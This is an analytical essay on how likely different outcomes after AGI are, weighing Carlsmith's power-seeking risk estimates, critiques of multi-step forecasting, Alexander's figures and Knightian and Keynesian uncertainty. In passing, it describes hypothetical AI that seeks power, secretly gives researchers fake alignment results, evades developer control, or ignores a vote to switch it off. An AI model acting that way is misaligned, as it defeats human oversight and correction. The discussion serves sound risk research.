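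Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how much warning people would get. Soares thinks that ability can jump. His example is that trained software engineers can achieve things in 100,000 hours that six-year-olds cannot achieve in a million. AI might therefore go from harmless to unstoppable with little in between. Carlsmith replies that the first planes flew only a few hundred feet, and that it took time to build one that could cross the Atlantic.

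Soares doubts that an AI disaster would help even if it came as a warning. Covid did trillions of dollars of damage, and Soares bet that governments would still not stop gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith counters that the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters but provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before being stopped, Carlsmith would expect research bans and even threats to bomb large computer clusters. Soares partly agrees, but considers a disaster of that size unlikely, because an AI able to do so much damage could probably kill everyone.

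The claim about wrong goals also has serious opponents. Alexander points out that language models understand human values well and seem surprisingly friendly. AI might also solve the alignment problem. If an AI good enough to do so arrives before one that could defeat humanity, companies could run millions of copies of it on the problem. A misaligned AI might do the work badly on purpose, but it would also want its successor to share its goals. It would therefore have to do good research in secret while giving people fake results, and Alexander thinks people could plausibly catch it.

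Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, but they think that governments could prevent this. Even someone who accepts the whole argument therefore needs to estimate how likely researchers are to build it that way before ranking extinction first. Suppose the chance of extinction is 90% if they do. If the chance that they do is 60%, extinction gets at least 54% and must rank first. If it is 30%, this route contributes only 27%, and another outcome could be more likely.

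### Rule by a well-meaning AI

Even if developers succeed and the first superintelligence means people well, they might still lose control, because keeping it would mean overruling decisions that are better than their own. A city council, for example, might have to approve an AI's plans for the water supply. The plans have worked for twenty years, no engineer can follow all the reasoning behind them, and the one time the council insisted on a change, people fell ill. The council can still reject a plan, but it now approves every one. The same thing could happen in ministries, courts and companies without anyone deciding that AI should rule. Amadori and colleagues include this gradual replacement of people by AI systems across economic, political and social life among the ways that humanity might lose control.

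Competition would speed up the process. A company that waits for a person to approve each decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and an army that waits could lose a war. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts under the name roon and claims that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original purpose.

People could try to stop this by keeping AI systems obedient, but if many groups each direct a superintelligence, one might use it to seize power or let it go wrong. Somebody would have to police these groups, and only another superintelligence could keep up. Mowshowitz discusses a proposal of this kind from Barak, who wants people to stay in charge while aligned AIs keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. The plan requires a limit on the speed of AI progress, but Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz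 considers such alternatives to rule by AI either unstable or worse.

Some of the people building AI expect this outcome. The developer whom Teslo met in San Francisco described it matter-of-factly, and Teslo found that many people there regard it as one of the better outcomes. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover and that support is even more common inside AI companies. Teslo found few concrete descriptions of how handover would work. One comes from Alexander, who, on Teslo's reading, would willingly tell a fully aligned, godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

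Leading figures at the AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, say they do not want handover. But the expectation of handover may be partly self-fulfilling, since developers who think that human control is already lost have less reason to design for it. On the other hand, people who work in the same few companies and talk mostly to one another have not reached their conclusions independently, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

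The weakest part of this case is the assumption that a well-meaning AI would rule. If meaning well includes respecting people's wishes, and most people don't want an AI to govern them, the AI might give advice, prevent disasters and leave everything else to voters. People would be in control as long as they could change this arrangement, for example by voting to switch the AI off. If the AI ignored that vote for their own good, they would be living in a controlling utopia, however rarely it interfered.

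People might also choose rule by AI. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI may be right, but wants humanity to choose it deliberately and with full knowledge. Rule by AI counts the same in the ranking whether people choose it or have it imposed on them.

Successful alignment makes one transformative outcome, a controlling utopia, more likely and the other, extinction, less likely. Two people can therefore agree that transformation is the most likely kind of outcome but disagree about which of the two to rank first.

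### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to quantify the danger. It is about AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith split the route from such systems to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Soares gave quick estimates for the same steps in comments on the report.

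| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Running product | Soares | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% | 85% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 90% | 77% |
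| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% | 73% |
| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 69% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% | 100% | 69% |

An existential catastrophe, in Carlsmith's sense, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. It doesn't require anyone to die, so 5% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Carlsmith also had little confidence in the figure. With low and high guesses for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and the central estimate itself moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

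A ranking of outcomes after AGI more or less assumes the first step of Carlsmith's argument, and removing that step raises the product of his original probabilities from 5.1% to 7.9%. The second step is also hard to doubt, because companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Removing it as well gives 9.9%, which is still far too low to rank catastrophe first. Anyone who uses this argument to rank catastrophe first must think that Carlsmith's other numbers are much too low.

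Soares does think so. His product is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and two steps account for most of that difference, a factor of more than five. One is how hard it is to build safe systems (40% for Carlsmith, 90% for Soares), and the other is whether the damage grows into a complete loss of power (40% for Carlsmith, 95% for Soares). They disagree about the second step partly because they disagree about sudden jumps in ability and about how people respond to warnings.

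### Does a long chain make disaster look unlikely?

Some critics think the method lowered Carlsmith's estimate. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates the problem with a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and put the overall chance at 2%. After Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%. Trump won the nomination.

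According to Yudkowsky, people who multiply the probabilities of a series of steps often forget to update each probability on the earlier steps having happened. If Trump had already cleared four hurdles, he was probably a stronger candidate than anyone had thought, and his chance of clearing the next one should have gone up. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps. And they overlook other ways of reaching the same result.

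The effect of failing to update can be large. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, each with a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. Now suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each step has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step considered alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all three is

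0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

or about three times as high. Once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, and the chance of the second rises to 82%. After both have happened, the chance of the third is 89%.

Soares suspects that something like this happened to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which produces about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. But Carlsmith also got about 5% from a three-step version, with steps at 65%, 35% and 20%. This is only a weak test of Soares's suspicion, because Carlsmith had already spent a long time with the six-step version. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three steps and 69% with six, a drop of only eight points. The gap between Soares and Carlsmith is more than 60 points with either version, and it comes mainly from their beliefs about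 AI and very little from the number of steps.

Soares also objects that Carlsmith's argument treats catastrophe as something that needs many things to go wrong, when one could equally treat survival as something that needs many things to go right. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research community is competent. If these have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. The same cautious approach can thus lead to a 5% chance of catastrophe or a 22.5% chance of survival, and nobody can coherently believe both because the chances of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%.

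Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin above 90% because avoiding it requires several things to go right. He argues that humanity must find a strategy for using AGI that prevents anyone from destroying the world, solve the technical problem of alignment, and have AI organisations that work well enough internally to do both. If the three are independent and each has a 46% chance of success, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.46³, or about 90%. Blocking one route to disaster can also open another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to powerful AI, which makes misuse harder but concentrates power.

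Carlsmith answers that people might survive without meeting all of Soares's conditions. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, and humanity might get through even with less than 20 years to prepare. Hidden causes could also make survival more likely, as well as disaster. If the same facts that make alignment easy also make AI organisations easier to run, then three conditions for survival with a 50% chance each could have a 36.5% chance of all holding, just as the three steps to disaster could.

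*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that listing separate routes to disaster can exaggerate the danger, just as listing the steps needed for disaster can understate it. If there are ten independent routes and each has a true chance of 3%, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 26%. Someone who thinks 3% is too precise and uses 10% for each route instead gets about 65%.

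A different objection, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, is that Carlsmith asks whether humanity avoids catastrophe, when humanity needs to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that stops one rogue AI in 2045 has avoided catastrophe so far, but it still has to deal with the next one. This is a good reason to expect the risk to be higher over longer periods, but not to think that safety is out of reach.

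Multiplication is still valid, but the conditional probabilities are hard to estimate well. A forecaster who has written down a chain in each direction can at least check whether the two answers are compatible.

### Alexander's figures for 2026

Alexander uses only two steps, both of which assume that AI has passed the "point of no return", after which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity, given how much companies now invest in safety. The figure would be 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives require. If the AIs don't eliminate humanity, Alexander gives a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way.

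The second figure applies to the remaining 80%, so the additional chance is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. This leaves 56% for everything else:

- 20%: the AI wants to eliminate humanity, and people can't stop it.
- 24%: humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way.
- 56%: neither happens.

These groups do not match the four outcomes. The 24% includes partly misaligned AI, AI that serves an abhorrent regime, and disasters on the way to superintelligence, such as a nuclear war or a bioweapon that kills everyone. If AI helped someone make that bioweapon, this report would count the result as extinction, so extinction's share could be more than 20%.

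A controlling utopia could fall into the second group or the third. Someone who thinks that humanity needs to direct its own future will put it in the second, because losing control permanently is itself a loss of potential. Someone who cares mainly about whether people flourish might put it in the third. Alexander's figures don't specify how much of either group it would make up. If AI rules benevolently in a quarter of the second group and nowhere in the third, a controlling utopia has a 6% probability, which makes it much less likely than extinction. If AI also rules benevolently in half of the third group, the probability rises to 34%, which makes a controlling utopia more likely than extinction.

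Alexander estimates a 40% chance that the world in 2100 looks like a utopia to its inhabitants, and a 20% chance that it also looks like one to people today. The difference includes worlds in which entertainment keeps people very happy while they lose important parts of human life. But people or an AI could run either kind of world, so the estimates don't settle whether extinction or rule by AI is the most likely outcome.

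The date matters as well. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI passes the point of no return within three years of AGI, 50% within ten years and 75% within fifty, assuming no international pause in AI research. If the split between the three groups is the same whenever this happens, the probabilities change as follows:

| Years after AGI | Point not yet passed | AI wants to eliminate humanity | Other permanent loss | Neither |
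|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 12% | 28% |
| 50 | 25% | 15% | 18% | 42% |

For the first few years after AGI, most of the probability is on worlds where people could still stop an AI that turned against them, and many of those would be worlds of inertia or complementarity. After fifty years, the largest share is in the last column. Whether those worlds support the case for transformation depends on how often a well-meaning superintelligence would leave the important decisions to people.

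## The case that no ranking can be justified

Carlsmith's 5%, Soares's 69% and Alexander's 20% all started as one person's judgement about events nobody has seen. Estimates from counting past technologies, a seemingly more objective method, ranged from 0.008% to 50%, depending on what counted as a trial. Some people conclude from spreads like these that nobody is in a position to rank the outcomes.

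Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known argument of this kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Their argument is about the probability that AI causes human extinction, but it also applies to rankings, because nobody can rank extinction above or below another outcome without some idea of its probability.

### Three ways to support a probability

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no other way, and they think none of the three works for forecasting extinction by AI.

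Past cases work well for car insurance, where comparing a customer with a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, a difference the insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much in predicting whether people will build superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it, the two things a forecaster most needs to know.

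Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no event has a single correct reference class, so extinction by AI differs from other events only in degree. The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone looked unique in 2015 but also fit the reference classes of failed negotiations and forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is much further from anything on record than a Greek exit was.

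A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Someone who knows that a shuffled pack has 52 cards and four aces can put the chance of drawing an ace at 1 in 13 without seeing a single draw. Asteroid forecasts combine theory with counting. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the frequency falls with size in a regular way. If objects 10 metres wide hit the Earth once a decade, and impacts become 200 times rarer with every tenfold increase in width, then objects 100 metres wide hit every 2,000 years, objects one kilometre wide every 400,000 years, and objects ten kilometres wide every 80 million years. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how energetic an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe by raising enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

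No theory connects today's AI to extinction in this way. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computing AGI needs by guessing how much computing the brain does, but Narayanan and Kapoor find those guesses far less reliable than the assumptions about asteroids. Even a perfect estimate would provide no evidence about whether people could control AGI.

Plenty of data would not be enough to justify a ranking either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the attacks in the data differ in size by a factor of about a thousand, and the estimate assumes that the curve holds for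 attacks up to ten million times larger than any of them. If the curve bends down only slightly, the estimate falls by a factor of a thousand or more.

The remaining basis for a ranking is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a judgement still has to rest on past cases or a theory, and that calling it a judgement only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. In the 2022 tournament they cite, some experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction were at least 100 times higher than others', even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. A good record of forecasting elections would not show which experts to trust, because the questions are so different and because, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a habit of overestimating rare risks barely affects a forecaster's score.

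Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends such judgements in general. If a team of engineers concludes that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, readers can't tell whether the team means 5% or one in a million, and a space agency might act differently in the two cases. A percentage removes the ambiguity, and it doesn't imply more knowledge than the speaker has. The right probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. Alexander adds that anyone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Most people reject that number, so they must think they know something relevant, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

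Alexander's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks probabilities of one-off events are meaningless, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that. They say they largely agree with Alexander and object only that the existing numbers for AI are unreliable. His argument shows that a person can have a credence of 20% in extinction, but not how to choose between one forecaster's 20% and another's 0.1%.

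Alexander argues that a knowledgeable person's estimate is useful even before anyone has read the reasoning behind it, just as it is useful to know that climatologists believe in global warming. But climatologists have earned trust with measurements and with models that other people can check. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament forecasters gave for their numbers and found mostly speculation that anyone might come up with. For example, forecasters wondered whether an AI would persuade its operators to give it control, or look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

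### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most published estimates of extinction are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among others who agree. In the AI safety community, people can show commitment by giving a high estimate. Many forecasters are close to effective altruism, a movement that gives a lot of attention to extinction risks. If there is little evidence to change people's minds, their estimates will depend largely on what they already believed.

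They find another reason in how forecasting sites score predictions. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* gets a penalty of −ln *p* if it happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The penalty is infinite for giving 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has an incentive to choose a number near the top of their range.

This second reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of some disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Reporting the average, 5.05%, gives the lowest expected penalty. This is also exactly the credence that the rules for credences require: half of 0.1% plus half of 10%. It may seem high because 1% is the natural midpoint when counting in tenfold steps, but the scoring rule rewards the forecaster for reporting the right credence, given what they believe.

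The way researchers ask the question can matter far more than the scoring rule. titotal reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for a percentage, the median answer for extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before completing "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. At least one of the two answers must be badly wrong, but we can't tell which from the survey. People may favour numbers above 1% when asked for a percentage, and the examples of rare events may have pushed them towards tiny ones.

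Modesty can also inflate an estimate. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a huge eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance of one at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Other biases push estimates down. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and they avoid information that would make them feel doomed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to suspect underestimates but find them less convincing. They also set these reasons aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to use high estimates to restrict others' freedom. That may be a fair rule for a debate about laws, but it doesn't work for ranking outcomes by likelihood, because an estimate that is too low distorts the ranking as much as one that is too high.

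### Futures without odds

The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Gamblers can calculate the odds of a dice roll in advance. A champagne maker has to learn from experience what share of bottles will burst, but that share hardly changes from year to year, so the maker can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight called both cases risk. He said a manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory faces uncertainty, because there is no set of similar decisions to count.

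Knight's dice correspond closely to Narayanan and Kapoor's category of theory, his bottles to past cases, and his factories to judgement. But Knight did not think people should refuse to judge under uncertainty. Running a business consists largely of such judgements, and Knight explained profit as the reward for making them well. A manufacturer who builds the factory has judged it worth the gamble, even if nobody can put a defensible number on its chances of success.

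In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell planned for this kind of uncertainty by giving managers several descriptions of the future oil market, without odds. Managers who get a single forecast plan for it, and those who get odds are tempted to plan only for the most likely case, so Wack wanted them to think through several. One of the futures included a sharp rise in the oil price, which happened in late 1973. But Wack's team did not treat all the futures as equally likely. They told managers that cheap oil would keep flowing, as many of them expected, only if three miracles happened at once.

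### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about describing possible futures without giving them probabilities. In 2000, the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which contained 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. In one group, A1FI, the world economy grows fast and runs on fossil fuels. In another, B1, incomes become more equal around the world and economies shift towards services and clean technology. None of the scenarios includes new policies to limit climate change. The report left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, described all the groups as "equally sound" and gave none of them a probability.

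The panel then used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4–5.8°C over the century. The top of the range had previously been 3.5°C, and nobody could tell from the new range whether 5.8°C was a serious possibility or a remote one.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 and was still objecting in 2006. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, argued that politicians have to weigh climate change against housing, health research and clean water, and can't do that without the odds. If scientists won't supply them, politicians will guess. Schneider asked colleagues who called the future unknowable why they weren't all working to stop the next ten-kilometre asteroid. They weren't because people know the odds of an impact, about one in 100 million a year, whereas Schneider put the chance of nasty effects from climate change at one in two or more.

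Schneider also thought some comparisons were easy. He asked the audience at every talk whether the egalitarian B1 scenario was more probable than the fossil-fuelled A1FI, and no more than half a dozen of the thousands who voted said yes.

Some researchers assigned the odds themselves. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes how Wigley and Raper calculated a 90% range of 1.7–4.9°C for warming between 1990 and 2100 by assuming that every scenario was equally likely. That assumption became the most controversial part of their work. The panel had said only that the scenarios were equally sound, and two scenarios can both be coherent and well researched even if one is ten times as likely as the other. But anyone who needed an average had to weight the scenarios somehow.

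Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied to Schneider that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) made the fuller case in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, separating the physical part of the problem from the social part. Researchers can estimate how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles by comparing models with temperature records that go back to 1856. They can't estimate changes in population, technology and politics this way, because the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. Lempert and colleagues also feared that decision-makers would believe whichever expert probabilities suited their values.

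Forecasting what people will do is also difficult because they react to forecasts. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered this problem largely intractable. If governments believe a forecast of very high emissions, they may cut emissions and make it false. A forecast of extinction by AI could also prove false if it frightened governments into preventing it.

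Any exact path for emissions has a probability close to zero, because there are endless possible paths. But according to the IPCC's summary of Dessai and Hulme's argument, a scenario can stand for a cluster of similar paths, and people can judge one cluster more or less likely than another.

A later dispute concerned the path RCP8.5, the highest in the set that replaced the scenarios of 2000. In this path, coal use grows roughly fivefold by 2100. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as Schneider had called A1FI, and readers took that to mean the expected future. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, defended the path as "neither problematic nor misleading". The climatologist Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the phrase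 "business as usual", but wrote in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that the change was not very substantive.

By 2026, the researchers who design climate scenarios had dropped the old worst case as "implausible", according to *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* (Cockerill, 2026). Their new set, described in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (2026), has high, medium and low levels of climate change, with the medium level tied to current policy. There is still confusion about whether such scenarios are forecasts. In September 2026, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells called the new ones "forecasts" in a newspaper article, and Pielke objected in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that they were not.

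Schneider was right that people would supply the missing odds. Wigley and Raper did so openly, as did everyone who read "business as usual" as "most likely", though without noticing. But Grubler and Nakicenovic were also right that the experts of 2001 could not be trusted to supply good odds. Schneider and nearly all of his audiences regarded the fossil-fuelled future as the realistic one, and 25 years later specialists ruled out a path much like it. That doesn't prove that B1 was more likely, but it is a reason to be wary of confidence that rests on general agreement.

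Climate researchers now follow neither side's original position. They ranked a path below the others by calling it implausible, but gave no odds for the rest. They could do this because they had two more decades of evidence about energy prices, coal and climate policy. Nobody has evidence of that kind about life after AGI.

### Policy without numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor restrict their claim to public policy. They don't object to academics forecasting extinction or to companies using the forecasts. But a government has to justify its policies to the people they burden. If it bans companies from publishing powerful AI models for anyone to download, it takes something valuable from people who did nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Under this rule, people may still rank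 the outcomes of AGI, but a government can't use such a ranking to justify a ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials read the numbers as forecasters intend. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her estimate of AI doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would set the threshold for optimism at about a thousandth of that. People still disagree about whether 15% is a lot, even if percentages are less ambiguous than words, as Alexander says.

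Forecasters reply that a number can be useful to a government even if nobody can defend its exact value, because changes in it are informative. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate was 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. During the same weeks, respectable publications ran articles arguing that Russia would not invade. An official who followed only the articles would have had a hard time combining them into an overall judgment.

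Numbers can also help people with different estimates agree on which events to watch for. Suppose one official puts the probability of extinction by AI at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. Both think that a certain event, such as an AI system evading its developer's control for months, is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. If the event happens, the first official should raise the estimate to about 1% and the second to about 53%. They still disagree about the probability, but they can agree in advance on roughly how much weight to give the event.

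Forecasts based on warning signs work only if the signs appear in time. Troops massing on a border, for example, are good evidence of a coming invasion, and people can photograph them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any similar evidence exists for extinction by AI, and Soares, who is far more worried than they are, also expects little warning. If Carlsmith is right to expect more, these forecasts should be more useful.

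People who refuse to use numbers still make a judgment about likelihood when they choose to do nothing. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if no official has estimated it.

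Narayanan and Kapoor face this problem themselves. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, partly because such restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" (the risk of an existential catastrophe). That claim compares the risk with restrictions to the risk without them, yet they argue in the same essay that nobody can estimate such risks reliably. A comparison can be easier to defend than a number, since a doctor may know that smoking raises a patient's risk without knowing how high it is. But a comparison still needs evidence, and they leave the argument for theirs to a later essay.

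They could instead argue that governments should leave people free unless someone shows good reason not to. This respectable political principle can justify leaving AI developers alone, but it isn't evidence that doing so is safe.

### Does the argument also rule out ranking inertia first?

If the argument is sound and nobody can say anything about the probability of extinction, then nobody can rank inertia first either. Ranking inertia first implies that extinction has a probability below 50%, and a person who had no idea how likely extinction is could not claim that.

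Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence supports a weaker conclusion than total ignorance. Suppose people can't agree on a probability for extinction but can justify a range, say from 0.01% to 12%. The other three outcomes and the catch-all then share at least 88%, so at least one of them has 22% or more, and extinction can't come first. We can't tell from the range which of the others comes first, because inertia, for example, could have 60% or 5%.

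Narayanan and Kapoor's later defence of continuity is open to their own objection to reference classes. If steam engines and dynamos are too unlike AGI for us to estimate the chance of extinction from them, they are also too unlike it for us to estimate the chance that offices and schools will change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that past technologies can provide "qualitative insights", and they attach no number to their "median outcome", but saying that inertia is more likely than extinction is still a claim about probabilities.

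A better defence is that the case for continuity also rests on causes of delay, such as safety testing, which people can keep checking as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor are also more comfortable with forecasts of AI's economic effects than with forecasts of extinction, because forecasters can build a track record on economic effects if the questions are clear. (Metaculus once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.) So there could eventually be good evidence about whether inertia is more likely than complementarity, even if there is none about extinction.

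People who rank extinction or rule by AI first can use the same defence. They can point to causes such as competition between developers and the usefulness of power for almost any goal, some of which researchers can test on existing systems. Anyone who accepts informal causal arguments for slow adoption has to consider these arguments too, even though they don't yield a reliable number.

Inertia needs evidence like any other outcome, though some people treat it as the default that everyone should believe until someone proves otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would take seriously an 80% forecast of aliens landing within ten years if it came without evidence. But people have good evidence against a landing, because they have looked for aliens for a long time and seen no sign of them, whereas several of the world's richest companies are trying to build AGI. In the climate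 debate, "business as usual" was a default that turned out to be implausible.

A consistent sceptic would therefore have to refuse to rank inertia above extinction over any period, however short. Few go that far, since almost anyone would say that in the first month after AGI most people will probably still be going to work and humanity will probably not be extinct.

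## The case for ranking some outcomes and leaving others unranked

Someone may be confident that survival is more likely than extinction in the first month after AGI, but unable to say whether extinction is more likely than a controlling utopia over fifty years. The middle position allows such gaps in a ranking.

### Keynes on probabilities without an order

The classic defence of leaving some probabilities unranked is *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), by the economist John Maynard Keynes. For Keynes, a probability is the degree of belief that a body of evidence justifies. He held that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked against each other.

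One of his examples was a lawsuit over a newspaper's beauty contest. Readers chose 50 finalists, and Seymour Hicks, a theatre man, was to pick 12 winners from them. One finalist never got a fair opportunity to see him, and sued for the loss of her chance. She had come top in her district, so her chance clearly ranked above that of finalists who had not, but nobody could say by how much.

In other cases, Keynes thought, probabilities cannot even be ranked. Suppose scientists test three generalisations. They run the most experiments on the first, vary the conditions most carefully for the second, and the third is the broadest. Keynes thought there was no answer to which is the most probable, because the grounds differ in kind. He thought there may also be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Someone who weighs the harmless record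 of past technologies against arguments about power-seeking AI is in a similar position.

Insurers will quote a price for almost anything, but Keynes did not accept their quotes as evidence that the chances involved have numerical values. In August 1912, Lloyd's of London quoted 60% to insure against Woodrow Wilson winning the US presidential election, 30% against Taft and 20% against Roosevelt. A broker who sold the same amount of cover on each would collect 110% of that amount and pay out 100%, whichever of them won. The broker could therefore profit even if the figures had little to do with the candidates' chances.

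Keynes pictured probabilities as points on many paths from impossibility to certainty. Two points on one path have an order, because one is nearer to certainty, but points on separate paths may have none. Broad (1922) explained in a review that paths can cross, which makes some indirect comparisons possible. A person may have no number for humanity's survival or extinction in the first month after AGI, but still be sure that survival is more likely than a coin landing heads and extinction is less likely, which is enough to rank survival above extinction.

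Ramsey (1922) objected that two probabilities might have an order that people fail to see because their logical insight is imperfect. Linguists who study words like "taller" and "likelier" widely assume that such comparisons always have an answer, and Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend this principle. But an order that nobody can detect doesn't justify a ranking. The dispute matters more when deciding whether to keep thinking, because better reasoning might reveal the order if Ramsey is right, whereas on Keynes's view only new evidence could create one.

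### Five rules, one of them disputed

Comparative probability is a theory that starts from judgements of the form "A is at least as likely as B" and not from numbers. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, sets out five rules proposed by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti:

- Something certain is likelier than something impossible.
- Everything is at least as likely as something impossible.
- If A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
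- Adding the same separate outcome to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the order. If complementarity is at least as likely as extinction, then "complementarity or inertia" is at least as likely as "extinction or inertia".
- For any A and B, either A is at least as likely as B or B is at least as likely as A.

The last rule, completeness, is the disputed one. Konek describes having no opinion about whether copper is more likely to pass one price by a certain year than nickel is to pass another. Completeness forbids this lack of opinion, but it is hard to see why it would be irrational. Many philosophers go further and argue that people with incomplete evidence *ought* to have incomplete opinions.

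Having no opinion about which of two outcomes is more likely is different from thinking them equally likely. Someone who considers complementarity and extinction exactly equally likely must consider "complementarity, or ten heads in a row from a fair coin" more likely than extinction, because the coin adds a little probability to that side. Someone with no opinion about the original pair would hardly form one because of an added 1 in 1,024 chance.

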